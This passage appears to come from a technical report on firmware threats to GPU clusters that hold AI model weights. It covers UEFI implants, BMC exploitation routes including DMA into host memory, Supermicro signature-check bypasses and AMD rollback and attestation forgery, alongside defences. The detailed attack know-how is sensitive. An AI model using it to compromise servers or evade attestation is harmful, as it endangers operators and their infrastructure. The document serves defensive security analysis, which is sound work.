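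Matsuo's Shade BIOS avoids most of the work of adapting an implant to an operating system. It keeps the firmware's own drivers in memory after Windows has started, so the implant can use the disk and network card without going through Windows. It depends on only one Windows kernel function, so porting it to Linux should require much less rebuilding than porting other bootkits.

The drawback is that the implant has to take each device away from the operating system while using it. Matsuo found that a network card taken this way loses its connection and can take about three minutes to recover. A laptop's owner might blame the Wi-Fi, but in a GPU cluster, losing a card that links the servers could stall a training run and lead engineers to investigate the machine. The technique would be safer for an attacker if it used a card that the workload rarely needs, or if it only read memory, which involves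 no device.

*Shade Core* (Matsuo, 2026) reports that many older UEFI attacks no longer work on modern PCs because a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, now protects the kernel by default. Matsuo responds with a class of attack that changes nothing loaded after the firmware. If it also works on Linux servers, a custom kernel would be much less of an obstacle.

### Reimaging, custom kernels and identical servers

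Operators of large clusters can reinstall servers often, load the operating system over the network at each start, compile their own kernels and use measured boot. Frontier developers publish little about which of these they do. The effects differ for a bootkit on disk and an implant in the UEFI flash chip:

| Practice | Bootkit on disk | Implant in UEFI flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reimaging | Removed, if the startup partition is also rewritten | Stays, but has to alter the new system |
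| System image loaded over the network | Does not run, if the machine starts nothing from disk | Runs first and can alter the image after it arrives |
| Custom or frequently changed kernel | May fail or crash the machine | The same, unless it avoids altering the kernel |
| Measured boot with attestation | Changed boot files show up | Changed firmware shows up if trustworthy code takes the first measurement |

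Reimaging and network loading defeat simpler ways of persisting, which gives an attacker more reason to use firmware. *How Many Million BIOSes Would You Like To Infect* made this argument in 2015 about a US military version of Linux that ran from read-only media and kept nothing between sessions. It concluded that attackers in the BIOS will always win against such systems, partly because they can hide in System Management Mode. "Always" is too strong today. Matsuo notes that on recent Intel machines with a feature that isolates this mode, most code running there can no longer reach the operating system's memory.

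Network loading also relies on the firmware's own network code, which has flaws too. Matrosov and Pagani list PixieFail, a set of flaws disclosed in 2024 in the network code of EDK II, some of high severity. An attacker already inside the cluster's network might use such a flaw to run code on a server as it starts, without administrator rights on that server.

An attacker with the administrator rights needed to install the implant can usually copy a custom kernel and adapt the implant to it. Later kernel updates are harder to handle. If the implant has a 90 percent chance of still working after each update, and the server's operator updates monthly, the chance that it works through a whole year is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. At 99 percent per update, the chance rises to about 89 percent, so an attacker who wants years of access has good reason to invest in code that adapts to new versions,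 or to keep a way of updating the implant.

An implant can also add a program to the initrd, which Ubuntu does not check, instead of modifying the kernel. This method would depend less on the exact kernel version. Attestation could reveal the added program if the measurements include the initrd and the implant cannot falsify them.

The uniformity of a cluster mostly helps the attacker. Lee and colleagues name the variety of hardware and firmware as one of the main obstacles to bootkits, and Bootkitty was almost useless against the public because it depended on one laptop and one kernel. In a cluster, thousands of servers may share the same motherboard, firmware version and kernel, so an implant built for that configuration could run on all of them. The attacker can buy the same server model and test on it until the implant no longer crashes.

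Identical servers also help defenders, who can compare them. If 4,000 servers should produce the same measurements and one does not, an automated check can find it without anyone knowing what the implant looks like. This fails if the attacker infected every server before the operator recorded the expected values, as could happen at the factory. It also depends on someone investigating the mismatch, and failed updates and replaced parts cause mismatches too.

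Security software is a weaker obstacle, since most of it loads after the firmware has run. According to Lee and colleagues, even the operating system cannot reliably verify its own integrity after an attack this early. They recommend hardware-based attestation and monitoring the Machine Owner Key list. An operator who knows exactly which keys should be on a cluster can easily check the list, and this check would have exposed Bootkitty's certificate.

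### How far Binarly's figures apply to servers

The widest public survey of UEFI flaws comes from Binarly. Matrosov and Pagani describe a dataset of 80,000 firmware images that spans more than ten years and covers about 10,000 recent device models. A quarter of those models had received no firmware in the previous two years. The average number of flaws per image is falling, but 98 percent of the firmware released in 2025 still contained at least one previously unknown high-severity flaw. That figure excludes known flaws, such as LogoFAIL, that a maker had failed to fix.

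The dataset mixes different kinds of machine, and the talk gives no separate figure for servers. The overall figure still sets a limit. If only 2 percent of images are free of high-severity flaws, and servers account for a share *s* of all images, then even if every clean image belonged to a server:

share of server images with a high-severity flaw ≥ 1 − 0.02 / *s*

| Servers' share of the 2025 images | Least possible share of server images with a high-severity flaw |
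|---|---|
| 25% | 92% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 2% or less | No limit |

The true share is probably well above these minimums, because servers and laptops share so much code and the clean images are unlikely to all be server firmware. The share for GPU servers is harder to judge, because they are a small part of the market and the talk's example vendors are Lenovo, Dell, HP and Intel. A large buyer can also demand better firmware from its supplier, or remove functions it does not need, such as custom logos.

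A firmware flaw typically lets an attacker who already has administrator rights run code with more privileges than the operating system. To persist, that code also has to run again after a restart and, in a cluster, after reimaging. Even a figure of 98 percent for GPU servers would therefore not mean that an implant could persist on 98 percent of them.

LogoFAIL achieves the first of these without changing the firmware, because the firmware reads the malformed image at every start. But the image is on the disk, so reimaging can remove it. Attacks that exploit flaws in how firmware reads its stored settings could last longer, and Matrosov and Pagani list several such flaws of high severity. The settings are on the flash chip, and a signature on the firmware code cannot cover them because they must remain changeable. Malicious data there could survive a disk replacement, at least until a firmware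 update fixes the flaw.

An implant that replaces firmware code, as the four Windows implants do, must get past the flash chip's write protection. On a server with a hardware root of trust, the altered code must also pass a check before the processors run it. The baseboard management controller, which can rewrite UEFI on many servers, is another possible route to the flash chip.

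## The baseboard management controller as a hiding place and a way into the host

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, flash chip and user accounts, and it often runs its own copy of Linux. Most laptops have no equivalent. Security software on the host cannot inspect the BMC.

The BMC is a better hiding place than the UEFI flash chip. A UEFI implant usually has to change Linux to stay active after startup, whereas a BMC implant runs alongside Linux and can stay idle for months before it touches the host. To clean the BMC, an operator usually has to install new firmware through the BMC itself, which is how iLOBleed could fake firmware updates.

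Few people may be watching for compromised BMCs. According to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026), companies often treat BMCs as a hardware matter, so two teams can each leave BMC security to the other. GPU clouds can also connect thousands of servers through shared management networks, where an attacker could use one compromised BMC to compromise others.

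### From the BMC into the host

The BMC exists to control the host, so several routes between them are ordinary product features. In *Lights Out*, an August 2026 talk, HD Moore catalogued 1,498 instances of BMC commands that affect the host, across 19 vendors. In 252 of them, the command can directly reach the processor, the host's memory or the UEFI flash chip. The others change startup settings, read the host's state or operate its console and power. Moore founded runZero, a company that sells tools for finding exposed devices.

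The remote console lets an attacker work as if standing at the server. In its study of BMC firmware, NVIDIA used the console to change the bootloader's settings and obtained a command line on the host without a username or password. The disk was unencrypted, so the team could read its contents. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but NVIDIA notes that an attacker could have turned it off through the BMC unless a password protected the UEFI settings. A UEFI password and disk encryption therefore limit this route. The attack also requires a restart, which people would notice during a training run, but an implant in the BMC can wait for planned maintenance.

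With virtual boot media, the BMC similarly presents a file to the host as if it were a USB disk, and the host starts the operating system in that file. The attacker can then read unencrypted drives or try to rewrite other firmware. Secure Boot limits this to software with a trusted signature, but many machines still trust old, flawed programs. On Dell's servers, the BMC also supplies small disk volumes at startup, and the host's processors run privileged code from them before the operating system loads. Moore points out that this is part of the design, so whoever controls the BMC controls what those volumes contain.

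Some BMCs can also write to the UEFI flash chip. NVIDIA's researchers found an interface for this in the firmware they studied and used it on a real system to change the host's stored settings and disable Secure Boot. *Breaking BMC* (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2023), by two members of the team, describes a longer attack that chained about a dozen flaws, starting with no knowledge of a remote BMC and ending with a persistent implant in the server's flash chip.

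This route matters most for a UEFI implant, because the attacker no longer has to defeat the protections that stop host programs from writing to the chip. A hardware root of trust can still reject altered UEFI code, but it may not reject an altered setting, because the code's signature does not cover settings. An operator who checks the measured boot records can detect the change, because those records normally include whether Secure Boot was on.

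With direct memory access (DMA), an attacker needs neither a restart nor a login. *Using your BMC as a DMA device*, by the French security company Synacktiv, describes how modified firmware on HPE's iLO 4 was used to find the Linux kernel in the host's memory and insert a module into it while it was running. The whole process took 2 minutes and 38 seconds and did not require knowing the kernel's location beforehand. Defenders can use the same access. In 2019, researchers used it to recover encryption keys from the memory of a host that the NotPetya malware had locked.

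Synacktiv's version read about one megabyte per second. At that speed, copying the 2 terabytes of host memory in a DGX B300 would take about 23 days. Synacktiv notes that a faster version is possible, but an attacker would do better to use DMA to take over the host's Linux system and then copy data through it at full speed.

Whether DMA works depends on the BMC's hardware. Many BMCs, including Supermicro's, use chips from the company ASPEED, which are harder to use this way than iLO 4. In a second talk also called *Lights Out*, Moore described how far the work had got by August 2026:

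| BMC hardware | Access to host memory | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| HPE iLO 4 | Reading and writing, demonstrated | Full access uses an HPE driver on the host, which the operator can block |
| ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500 | Reading and writing below 4 gigabytes; attack unfinished | The IOMMU, and the small part of memory within reach |
| ASPEED AST2600 | Writing to any address over one internal connection, but not reading; attack unfinished | The chip cannot easily start DMA of its own |

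The older ASPEED chips can access only four gigabytes of host memory, or 0.2 percent of a B300's, so most data would be out of reach. The kernel might still be accessible, since it was within the first gigabyte in Synacktiv's demonstration.

The firmware's settings determine whether the IOMMU is on, and Moore describes changing those settings from the BMC so that the host starts without it. An operator who relies on the IOMMU therefore needs to protect those settings and check after each start that the IOMMU is active.

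### From the host into the BMC

Servers have an internal channel that lets the operating system communicate with the BMC, for example to read temperatures. It normally requires no login. OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware that several makers build on, gives every command from this channel administrator rights. An attacker with root access (full administrator rights) on the host's Linux system can therefore create a BMC account, change its password or install new firmware. HPE's servers have their own version of the channel, which logs local programs in automatically.

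Operators can close or narrow this channel. OpenBMC has a filter that permits only listed commands, but operators have to turn it on. Lenovo lets administrators choose how much the channel can do. Moore reports that companies renting out whole physical servers disable the channel because every customer has root access on the host. Disabling it is less convenient for administrators, who can no longer manage the BMC from Linux.

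Attackers can also get into ASPEED's chips through several hardware connections that let software on the host read and write all of the BMC's memory and reach its flash controller. Researchers disclosed the problem in January 2019 under the name Pantsdown, but manufacturers shipped affected products for years afterwards. BMC firmware can switch off each connection, although according to Moore an attacker can sometimes undo these protections later.

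These routes can turn a single break-in into lasting access. An attacker who gets root access on a GPU server for one afternoon can install an implant in the BMC and delete every trace from Linux. The implant survives when the operator reinstalls Linux and can attack the new system through the console, the flash chip or DMA. If the operator cleans only the BMC, an implant left on the host can infect it again, so the operator has to clean both before either can reinfect the other.

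Other parts of the server can also attack the BMC. The BMC queries network cards, power supplies and the GPU board over a shared bus for information about them, and Moore found BMC code that relies on the lengths these parts report. A malicious part could report a false length and overrun the BMC's memory. The attacker would first have to control such a part, through the supply chain or a flaw in its firmware. GPU servers contain more parts with their own firmware than ordinary servers do, which gives an attacker more candidates.

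### Flaws found in the BMCs of GPU servers

NVIDIA's study covered BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI). The team found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits without the source code. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the makers whose products use AMI's BMCs.

The most serious flaw was in the login code. The firmware copied the user's input into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, so an input that was too long overwrote the memory after it, including the address of a function that the BMC was about to call. An attacker could replace that address and run code on the BMC before logging in.

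Modern systems have several defences against this kind of attack, and the firmware lacked them:

- It did not load code at random addresses, which would have made the attacker's targets harder to find.
- It allowed code to run from the stack, a part of memory meant for temporary data.
- It had no marker values on the stack to reveal an overflow.
- It did not check that the program's jumps led to legitimate places.
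- It did not confine programs to a sandbox.

NVIDIA described the exploitation as "not difficult" for this reason.

Password handling was another weakness. Many BMCs accept commands over IPMI, an old management protocol, as well as over Redfish, its web-based successor. During an IPMI login, the BMC sends a value calculated from the account's password before the client has proved that it knows the password. An attacker can then guess passwords on another computer until one produces the same value. These guesses never reach the BMC, so it doesn't lock the account. The attacker needs a valid username first. NVIDIA's team could work one out from tiny differences in response time, because the firmware compared names one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch.

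It is unclear how far the study applies to the DGX H100, NVIDIA's earlier eight-GPU server. NVIDIA described the firmware as commonly used in data centres but did not name the machine on which its researchers disabled Secure Boot. Its article mentions the DGX H100 as a system that relies on a BMC and shows that BMC's control screen. Tereshkin and Zabrocki wrote in their talk summary that the work began with an analysis of NVIDIA hardware, which they did not name either.

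INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25528* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the DGX H100 that could let an attacker overflow the BMC's memory over the network without logging in. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25531* (2023) describes poorly protected login details on the same BMC. Both flaws affect BMC firmware older than version 23.08.18. A bulletin from Cybersecurity Help lists 15 flaws in the DGX H100's BMC, including one that leaks information through timing. The DGX H100 therefore very probably had many of the flaws in the study. Its BMC could probably also have disabled Secure Boot by writing to the flash chip, but this is unconfirmed.

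Researchers found a later flaw in AMI's firmware, CVE-2024-54085, and attackers then exploited it. The BMC has an interface for requests from its own host, and a remote attacker could use it to bypass the login by forging one header in a web request. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, with 16 July as the deadline for action. It was the first BMC flaw on that list. The entry does not identify the attackers or their victims.

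According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, a new flaw appeared after AMI had fixed one from 2023 with much the same effect. Eclypsium confirmed the new flaw on HPE's Cray XD670, which HPE's specifications list as an eight-GPU server with NVIDIA H100s or H200s. Its BMC has a dedicated network port, a remote console and virtual boot media. The flaw, which attackers exploited in 2025, was therefore present on the kind of server that can train and run large models. That does not mean they attacked such a server, and AMI had already supplied a fix, which each manufacturer then had to pass on to its customers.

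Other BMCs have since had comparable flaws. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes a 2026 flaw in Cisco's server controllers that let an attacker change the administrator's password without logging in.

### How far Moore got on each vendor's BMC

Moore's two talks cover a much wider range of BMCs. The aim was to get from a network connection, with no login, to running code on the host. To do that, an attacker has to open a session, become an administrator, run code on the BMC, make it persist and then reach the host. Moore concluded that chained flaws can give an attacker administrator or root control of the BMC, but that changing its firmware is hard and reaching the host is harder.

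Moore showed a nearly complete path into the host on HPE's iLO 4. The BMC's SSH server, which handles encrypted remote logins, mishandles the length of a packet before login. On real hardware, Moore used this flaw to read the factory password from the BMC's storage, and the password worked for an administrator login. Even if the server's owner has changed the password, the flaw lets an attacker run code on the BMC. The attacker can then access host memory by the route Synacktiv demonstrated.

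Some newer GPU servers also use iLO. HPE's *AI Servers* lists iLO 6 as the management controller of the ProLiant Compute XD685, which holds eight GPUs from NVIDIA or AMD. Moore's most detailed results were on iLO 4, two generations older, so they do not prove the same path exists on an XD685.

Supermicro's BMCs accepted the last message of a login even if the earlier message identifying the user had never arrived. Another flaw let a low-privilege user become an administrator, who could then upload a configuration archive containing a file that the BMC runs at every start. The BMC did not check a signature on the archive, and a factory reset did not remove the file. Moore demonstrated this on about four hardware generations. The technique leaves the firmware unchanged, so a firmware signature check would pass, much as FIRESTARTER survived on Cisco's firewalls through a configuration file.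 In August 2026 Moore described a DMA attack on the host from these BMCs as "very close". An administrator could already reach the host through the remote console and virtual boot media.

OpenBMC matters for the future because so many manufacturers use it. According to TechSpot, the login-sequence flaws Moore reported affect OpenBMC and systems derived from it, including some of NVIDIA's. Moore's product comparison included the BlueField-3 cards used in the DGX B300. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's website, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login and gain higher privileges.

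### How many BMCs are easy to exploit

Moore scanned about 125,000 management devices on the public internet and analysed a sample of about 130,000 inside company networks. Nearly all of the internal devices were BMCs, compared with about two-thirds of those on the internet.

| Share of devices | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable without a login, through flaws known earlier | 2.0% | 8.3% |
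| Exploitable without a login, with Moore's findings added | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Trivially exploitable, including weak or default passwords (second talk) | 21% | 30% |
| Gave out a password value for offline guessing | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The two talks evidently counted somewhat differently, since adding weak passwords should not lower the internet figure from 22.9 to 21 percent. Roughly a fifth of the internet devices were decoys that security researchers run to observe attackers. The scanner skipped them, but they remained in the total. Excluding them raises the internet figure from 22.9 to about 29 percent, almost the same as inside company networks. By this measure, internal BMCs are no safer than exposed ones, though they are harder to reach.

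These percentages do not apply directly to a GPU cluster because they describe a mixture of old and new servers from many makers, whereas a cluster's servers may all have the same BMC and firmware version. In a cluster of 1,000 identical servers, a flaw is likely to affect nearly all of them or none. The internal figure of 29 percent is therefore closer to a rough chance that the whole cluster is vulnerable than to an estimate that 290 of its servers are. That chance should be lower for a careful operator with new hardware, but nobody has published a comparable survey of frontier developers' clusters.

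Passwords are easier to fix. Some iLO 4 factory passwords have eight digits, which gives 100 million possibilities, and a single GPU can try them all in seconds. HPE's other factory passwords use a set of 34 characters, and eight characters from that set give 1.8 trillion possibilities. If the first search took ten seconds, the second would take about two days at the same speed. A long random password would make guessing impractical, even on a BMC that gives out the value needed to check guesses.

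### What AI contributed

Moore used AI models to search the firmware on a scale that would once have needed a large team. Between 1 July and 2 August 2026, the project processed 38 billion tokens in 206 sessions. Only 161 million of those were new output; the rest was material the models reread. The models helped unpack firmware from 40 vendors, turn it into readable code, look for flaws and test them on emulated or real BMCs.

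The result was 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity, and 35 drafted advisories for eight vendors. There were also 396 write-ups of failed experiments, more than three for each confirmed finding. Most leads were wrong, so much of the effort went into disproving them. The models also differed in what they found. When Moore gave eight of them the same iLO 4 code, all eight found some of the 12 known problems, but each of the two most elusive was found by only one.

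A state would need far fewer than Moore's 38 billion tokens to attack one model of GPU server. Moore spent half of them measuring how common the flaws were and another tenth drafting advisories. Developing exploits took 6 percent, and reproducing flaws and emulating firmware took 14 percent, across dozens of vendors. The firmware is also often public, and for 33 of the 40 vendors Moore could extract a complete file system with standard tools and no secret keys.

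A standard state operation (OC4) could very probably find its own way into a chosen BMC even without AI. AI may help weaker attackers more, who can now do some of this work with ten people or fewer. Makers can use the same methods to find and fix flaws, but their customers still have to install the fixes.

### What an isolated management network stops

Operators of GPU clusters have a good reply to much of this: their BMCs are not on the internet. In a well-run cluster, only a few administrators and management programs can connect to the management network. How much this helps depends on where the attack starts:

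| Starting point | What researchers showed from there | Effect of isolating the management network |
|---|---|---|
| Network access to the BMC, no login | Moore's four chains on three vendors' firmware, NVIDIA's overflow in the login code, CVE-2024-54085, the password leak in IPMI | Blocks the attack unless the attacker gets onto that network |
| Administrator login on the BMC | Console, boot media, NVIDIA's change to Secure Boot, Supermicro's persistent configuration file, most of Moore's 123 findings | Blocks outsiders, but not a stolen login used from an approved machine |
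| Root access on the host | New BMC accounts and firmware, reading and writing BMC memory | None |
| A malicious part inside the server | Overrunning the BMC's memory, where the firmware has the flaw | None |

Isolating the baseboard management controller is probably the most useful single measure against an attacker who starts on the internet, because the attacker would first need a foothold inside the cluster. Isolation would have blocked direct attacks from the internet through CVE-2024-54085 even before a fix existed.

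An operator can mistakenly believe a BMC is isolated. Some servers let the BMC share the host's network port, which puts the BMC on the same network as the workload. On several makers' servers, an administrator command can switch the BMC to this mode. The DGX B300 and the Cray XD670 have a dedicated BMC port, but the operator still has to confirm that the BMC uses only that port.

Software that manages the cluster can also link the two sides. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that prepares physical servers for their users. A user with permission to deploy a server could make Ironic send commands of their choice to that server's BMC. The user doesn't need a direct connection to the management network, because Ironic already has one.

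BMCs may be able to reach one another over the management network. An attacker with root access to an unimportant server could take over its BMC from the host, use it to attack other BMCs, and through them enter the hosts that handle the weights. Barriers between the hosts' own networks would not stop this. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that the new flaws may allow attackers to get around network segmentation.

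Moore therefore recommends giving each BMC its own virtual network where possible. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 2,000 servers share a management network and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of an intruder gaining root access. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one server gives the intruder a way in is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent

If the BMCs cannot reach one another, an attacker can get in directly only through the servers that handle the weights. With 20 such servers, the chance falls to about 2 percent. The starting figure is only an illustration, but the chance falls because fewer servers can serve as an entrance.

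Isolating the management network does not stop an attacker with root access on a host from moving into that server's own BMC. This is the attacker who matters most here. A state that wants to plant an implant remotely will often begin with root access, since that is also the usual starting point for writing to the UEFI flash chip. Closing the host's channel and ASPEED's hardware connections does help. If any of them remains open, the remaining defense against a lasting implant in the BMC's firmware is whatever checks that firmware before it runs.

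## What hardware roots of trust block and how they have been bypassed

A hardware root of trust is a chip, or fixed code inside a chip, that checks firmware before it runs. It is meant to stop an attacker who can write to a server's flash chips from running altered firmware. In the attacks on Cisco's firewalls, investigators found RayInitiator only on models without such a check. Many GPU servers have one, so whether an implant would work on them depends on which firmware the check covers and whether the check is sound.

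### How the check works

The check relies on digital signatures. The manufacturer computes a hash of its firmware and signs that hash with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but creating a valid one takes the private key. When the server gets power, it goes through these steps:

1. The chip runs code that the manufacturer built into the silicon and that nobody can change afterwards.
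2. This code obtains the manufacturer's public key. Some chips hold only a hash of the key, which takes up less space. The flash chip then supplies the key, and the code accepts it only if the hash matches.
3. The code hashes the first piece of firmware in flash and uses the key to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, that piece runs and checks the next piece in the same way.

The chain of trust ends at the first component that starts another without checking it. Before that point, changing one byte of firmware changes its hash, so the old signature no longer matches. To get modified firmware accepted, an attacker needs the private signing key or a flaw in the signature check.

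The fixed code has to be right when the chip leaves the factory. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) explains that attackers cannot alter such code, but the manufacturer cannot repair it either. The 2017 document was a draft of SP 800-193, which NIST finalized in May 2018.

### Blocking, detecting and recovering

The guideline separates three functions, and a server can have one without the others:

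- Protection keeps altered firmware out of the flash chip, mainly by accepting only signed updates and blocking every other way of writing.
- Detection finds altered firmware that got in anyway. The machine can then refuse to start or alert an administrator.
- Recovery restores a good copy, for example from a second flash chip.

According to *Signed Recovery*, a chapter of a guide to UEFI startup, Intel's BIOS Guard and signed updates provide protection, while its Boot Guard provides detection.

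Two of the guideline's requirements are directly relevant to the attacks on baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A device may accept an unsigned update only if someone physically at the machine approves it, and approval through a remote console does not count. The update mechanism must also be able to block older versions with known flaws. Regenscheid is less confident about stored settings, because the operating system often needs to change them and malware can use the same interface to make changes that are valid in form but harmful.

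Automatic recovery has drawbacks for an operator worried about state attackers. A server that quietly overwrites an implant with clean firmware may destroy the only evidence of a serious intrusion, so Regenscheid recommends keeping a copy of the altered firmware where practical. Recovery can also reinstall the version that the attacker exploited, allowing the same attack to work again.

In attestation, a machine called the verifier sends the server a random number, which the server must include in the signed report it sends back. This stops an attacker from replaying a report made before the infection. The verifier also uses the chipmaker's certificate to check that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

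Attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. In August 2026, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* listed a flaw in the reference code for TPMs, the security chips that hold measured boot records. An attacker with high privileges on the machine could falsify attestation keys by measuring how long certain decryptions take.

### What the main designs cover

Intel and AMD build their checks into the processor. With Boot Guard, an Intel processor first runs a module signed by Intel. The module checks the first block of UEFI against a key whose hash the server's manufacturer has permanently burned into fuses. That block then has to check the rest of UEFI.

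AMD's processors contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor. Its fixed code always checks AMD's own firmware, according to Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). It checks UEFI only if the manufacturer has burned fuses to turn on a feature called Platform Secure Boot. The vast majority of motherboard makers leave this feature off. One likely reason is that turning it on permanently ties the processor to one maker's boards, which makes the chip harder to reuse or resell.

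These processor checks do not cover the BMC, which has its own processor and starts first. Many customers add a separate root-of-trust chip because of this kind of limited scope, according to *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, from the same guide as *Signed Recovery*. Such a chip can sit between the flash and the processor that reads it and keep the machine from starting until the firmware passes. Titan, which Google described in 2017, works this way in the company's own servers.

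NVIDIA's eight-GPU systems also use separate chips. On the DGX H100, one guards UEFI, another guards the BMC, and the GPU tray has more. Caliptra is instead an open design that chipmakers can build into processors, GPUs and other chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022. It mainly measures the first firmware that its chip runs and attests to it.

| Design | Location | What it covers | What it leaves out |
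|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Boot Guard | Processor and chipset | First block of UEFI, which must check the rest | BMC, GPUs, network cards, drives |
| AMD Secure Processor | Processor | AMD's own firmware; early UEFI code if Platform Secure Boot is on | The same parts, and UEFI on most boards |
| Google Titan | Separate chip | Startup firmware of Google's servers | Parts without such a chip; other companies' servers |
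| Caliptra | Inside a processor, GPU or other chip | Measurement and attestation of that chip's first firmware | Other chips on the board; all older hardware |
| NVIDIA's separate chips | Motherboard and GPU tray | UEFI, the BMC and firmware on the GPU tray | Drives and power supplies, which need their own checks |

No single root-of-trust design covers a whole GPU server. NVIDIA lists 21 kinds of component with firmware for the DGX B300. If each independently had a 95 percent chance of having a sound firmware check, the chance that all 21 did would be 0.95²¹, or about 34 percent. A gap in a network card's check matters more than one in a power supply's, because the card may be able to access host memory through DMA.

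### Supermicro's three repairs

Supermicro, a large server maker, needed three attempts to fix the signature check on its BMC firmware. NVIDIA's offensive security team found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a patch in January 2025. According to Binarly (2025), an attacker needed administrator rights on the host or in the BMC's web panel.

The check runs when someone uploads new BMC firmware. An earlier post by Anton Ivanov, a researcher at Binarly, describes three steps:

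1. The BMC takes Supermicro's public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the uploaded file.
2. It reads a table in the uploaded file that lists the parts of the firmware, and computes one hash over all the parts that count as signed.
3. It uses the key to compare this hash with the signature, and installs the file if they match.

The rule therefore amounts to:

accept the file if hash(parts listed in its table) = hash that Supermicro signed

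Because the table arrives with the file, an attacker can choose what the BMC hashes. The attacker takes a genuine file, moves part of it into unused space, changes the table to list the new location and puts malicious code where the part used to be. The BMC hashes the genuine part, finds that the signature matches and installs the whole file, including the malicious code.

A sound check has to meet two conditions. The signature must cover all the code that will run, and it must cover the table. Supermicro's first two repairs restricted what a forged table could contain without ensuring that the signature covered it. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, explains how Binarly bypassed both:

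| Repair | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Listed parts had to be in approved positions, and only approved parts could count as signed | The BMC still used the first table it found. Binarly put a forged table before the genuine one and listed all the genuine content as a single approved part |
| September 2025 | The table had to be in its usual position, and some listed part had to cover that position | A part one byte long was enough, so nearly all of a forged table could stay outside the signature |
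| January 2026 | The table in use had to be inside the signed content, or parts could no longer move to unused space | Ivanov found no way past it |

The September update for one of the boards, the X12STW-F, also removed the restrictions added in January, which made the next bypass easier. Binarly reported a bypass to Supermicro on 16 October 2025, and *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (Binarly, 2026) dates Supermicro's public disclosure to 17 January 2026. An operator who installed every update on its release day would still have been vulnerable for a year.

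The case also shows how little a root of trust may cover. Supermicro advertised one for the BMC on another board, the X13SEM-F, but that root of trust checked only the bootloader at startup, not the Linux kernel that the bootloader starts. The upload check was the kernel's only protection, so once Binarly bypassed it, the altered kernel ran whether the root of trust was on or off.

Ivanov noted two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro did not change its signing keys, so the signatures on old, vulnerable versions are still valid. The new software rejects those versions only because their parts are in positions it no longer allows. On the X13SEM-F, Supermicro put the fix in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier check ran in an isolated environment. An attacker with root access to the BMC could therefore bypass the fix, and Moore's research showed that chained flaws can give that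 access.

Binarly tested ordinary server boards, so its results do not prove that Supermicro's GPU servers had the same flaws. Some probably did, because a wide range of Supermicro's products use the same checking method as the X12STW-F.

### Rollback to old signed firmware

A firmware signature normally stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the firmware. Unless the server also enforces a minimum version, an attacker can reinstall the flawed version and exploit it.

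AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin of 11 August, describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the AMD Secure Processor, which is the root of trust. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) explains that AMD patched the flaw in 2024 but that reverting to earlier firmware exposes it again. Both companies state that the attack requires physical access. That rules out a purely remote attack, but not one by an insider or by someone who intercepts the server during delivery.

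The affected processors span three generations of AMD's EPYC server line, including the 9005 series. Supermicro lists about 40 affected board types, some of which it uses in GPU servers. AMD released fixes for the main server models to manufacturers in November and December 2025, but Supermicro was still testing affected products in August 2026.

AMD's update for EPYC 7003 ("Milan"), the oldest of the three generations, did not raise the bootloader version shown in attestation reports. A verifier that checks only this number cannot determine whether the server has the fix.

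Shen and Qin rolled back the firmware on Milan without physical access by using the BMC to write an older version to the server's flash chip. They then exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD had signed the encrypted version of the firmware, so an attacker who changed the decryption key could make the file decrypt into different instructions without altering the file or its signature.

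A wrong key normally produces nonsense, but the attacker can try keys until the first 32-bit instruction happens to be a jump to malicious code already in the chip's memory. That takes about 2³² attempts, or a few minutes on average. The server then starts normally with the attacker's code inside its root of trust. The attack also defeats Platform Secure Boot, so a UEFI implant could pass even on a Milan server whose maker had turned that protection on.

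AMD's answer to rollback was to make old firmware reveal itself in attestation. Each chip contains a root secret, and its fixed code derives the report-signing key from that secret and the firmware's version number *v*:

starting value for version *v* = root secret hashed (255 − *v*) times

Version 10 of the firmware can compute the values for versions 9 and below by hashing further. It would have to reverse a hash to get the value for version 11, which is infeasible. An attacker who rolls back to version 10 should therefore be unable to sign a report that claims version 11.

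Shen and Qin broke this scheme by extracting the root secret, which the chip stores in 256 fuses. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses but not from burning them. The researchers could burn one fuse, restart the server and see whether the derived key changed. If it changed, the fuse had been intact and stood for a zero. If not, the fuse had already been burned and stood for a one. Repeating this for every fuse reveals the whole secret, but at ten minutes per restart it would take about 43 hours, which a cluster operator ought to notice. A second method needs far fewer restarts, because the attacker burns the hash of a new public key into the chip and signs malicious firmware with the matching private key.

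With the root secret, an attacker can forge attestation reports for any firmware version, even one that AMD has not yet released. The server would then appear fully updated to the operator's verifier while running old firmware under the attacker's control.

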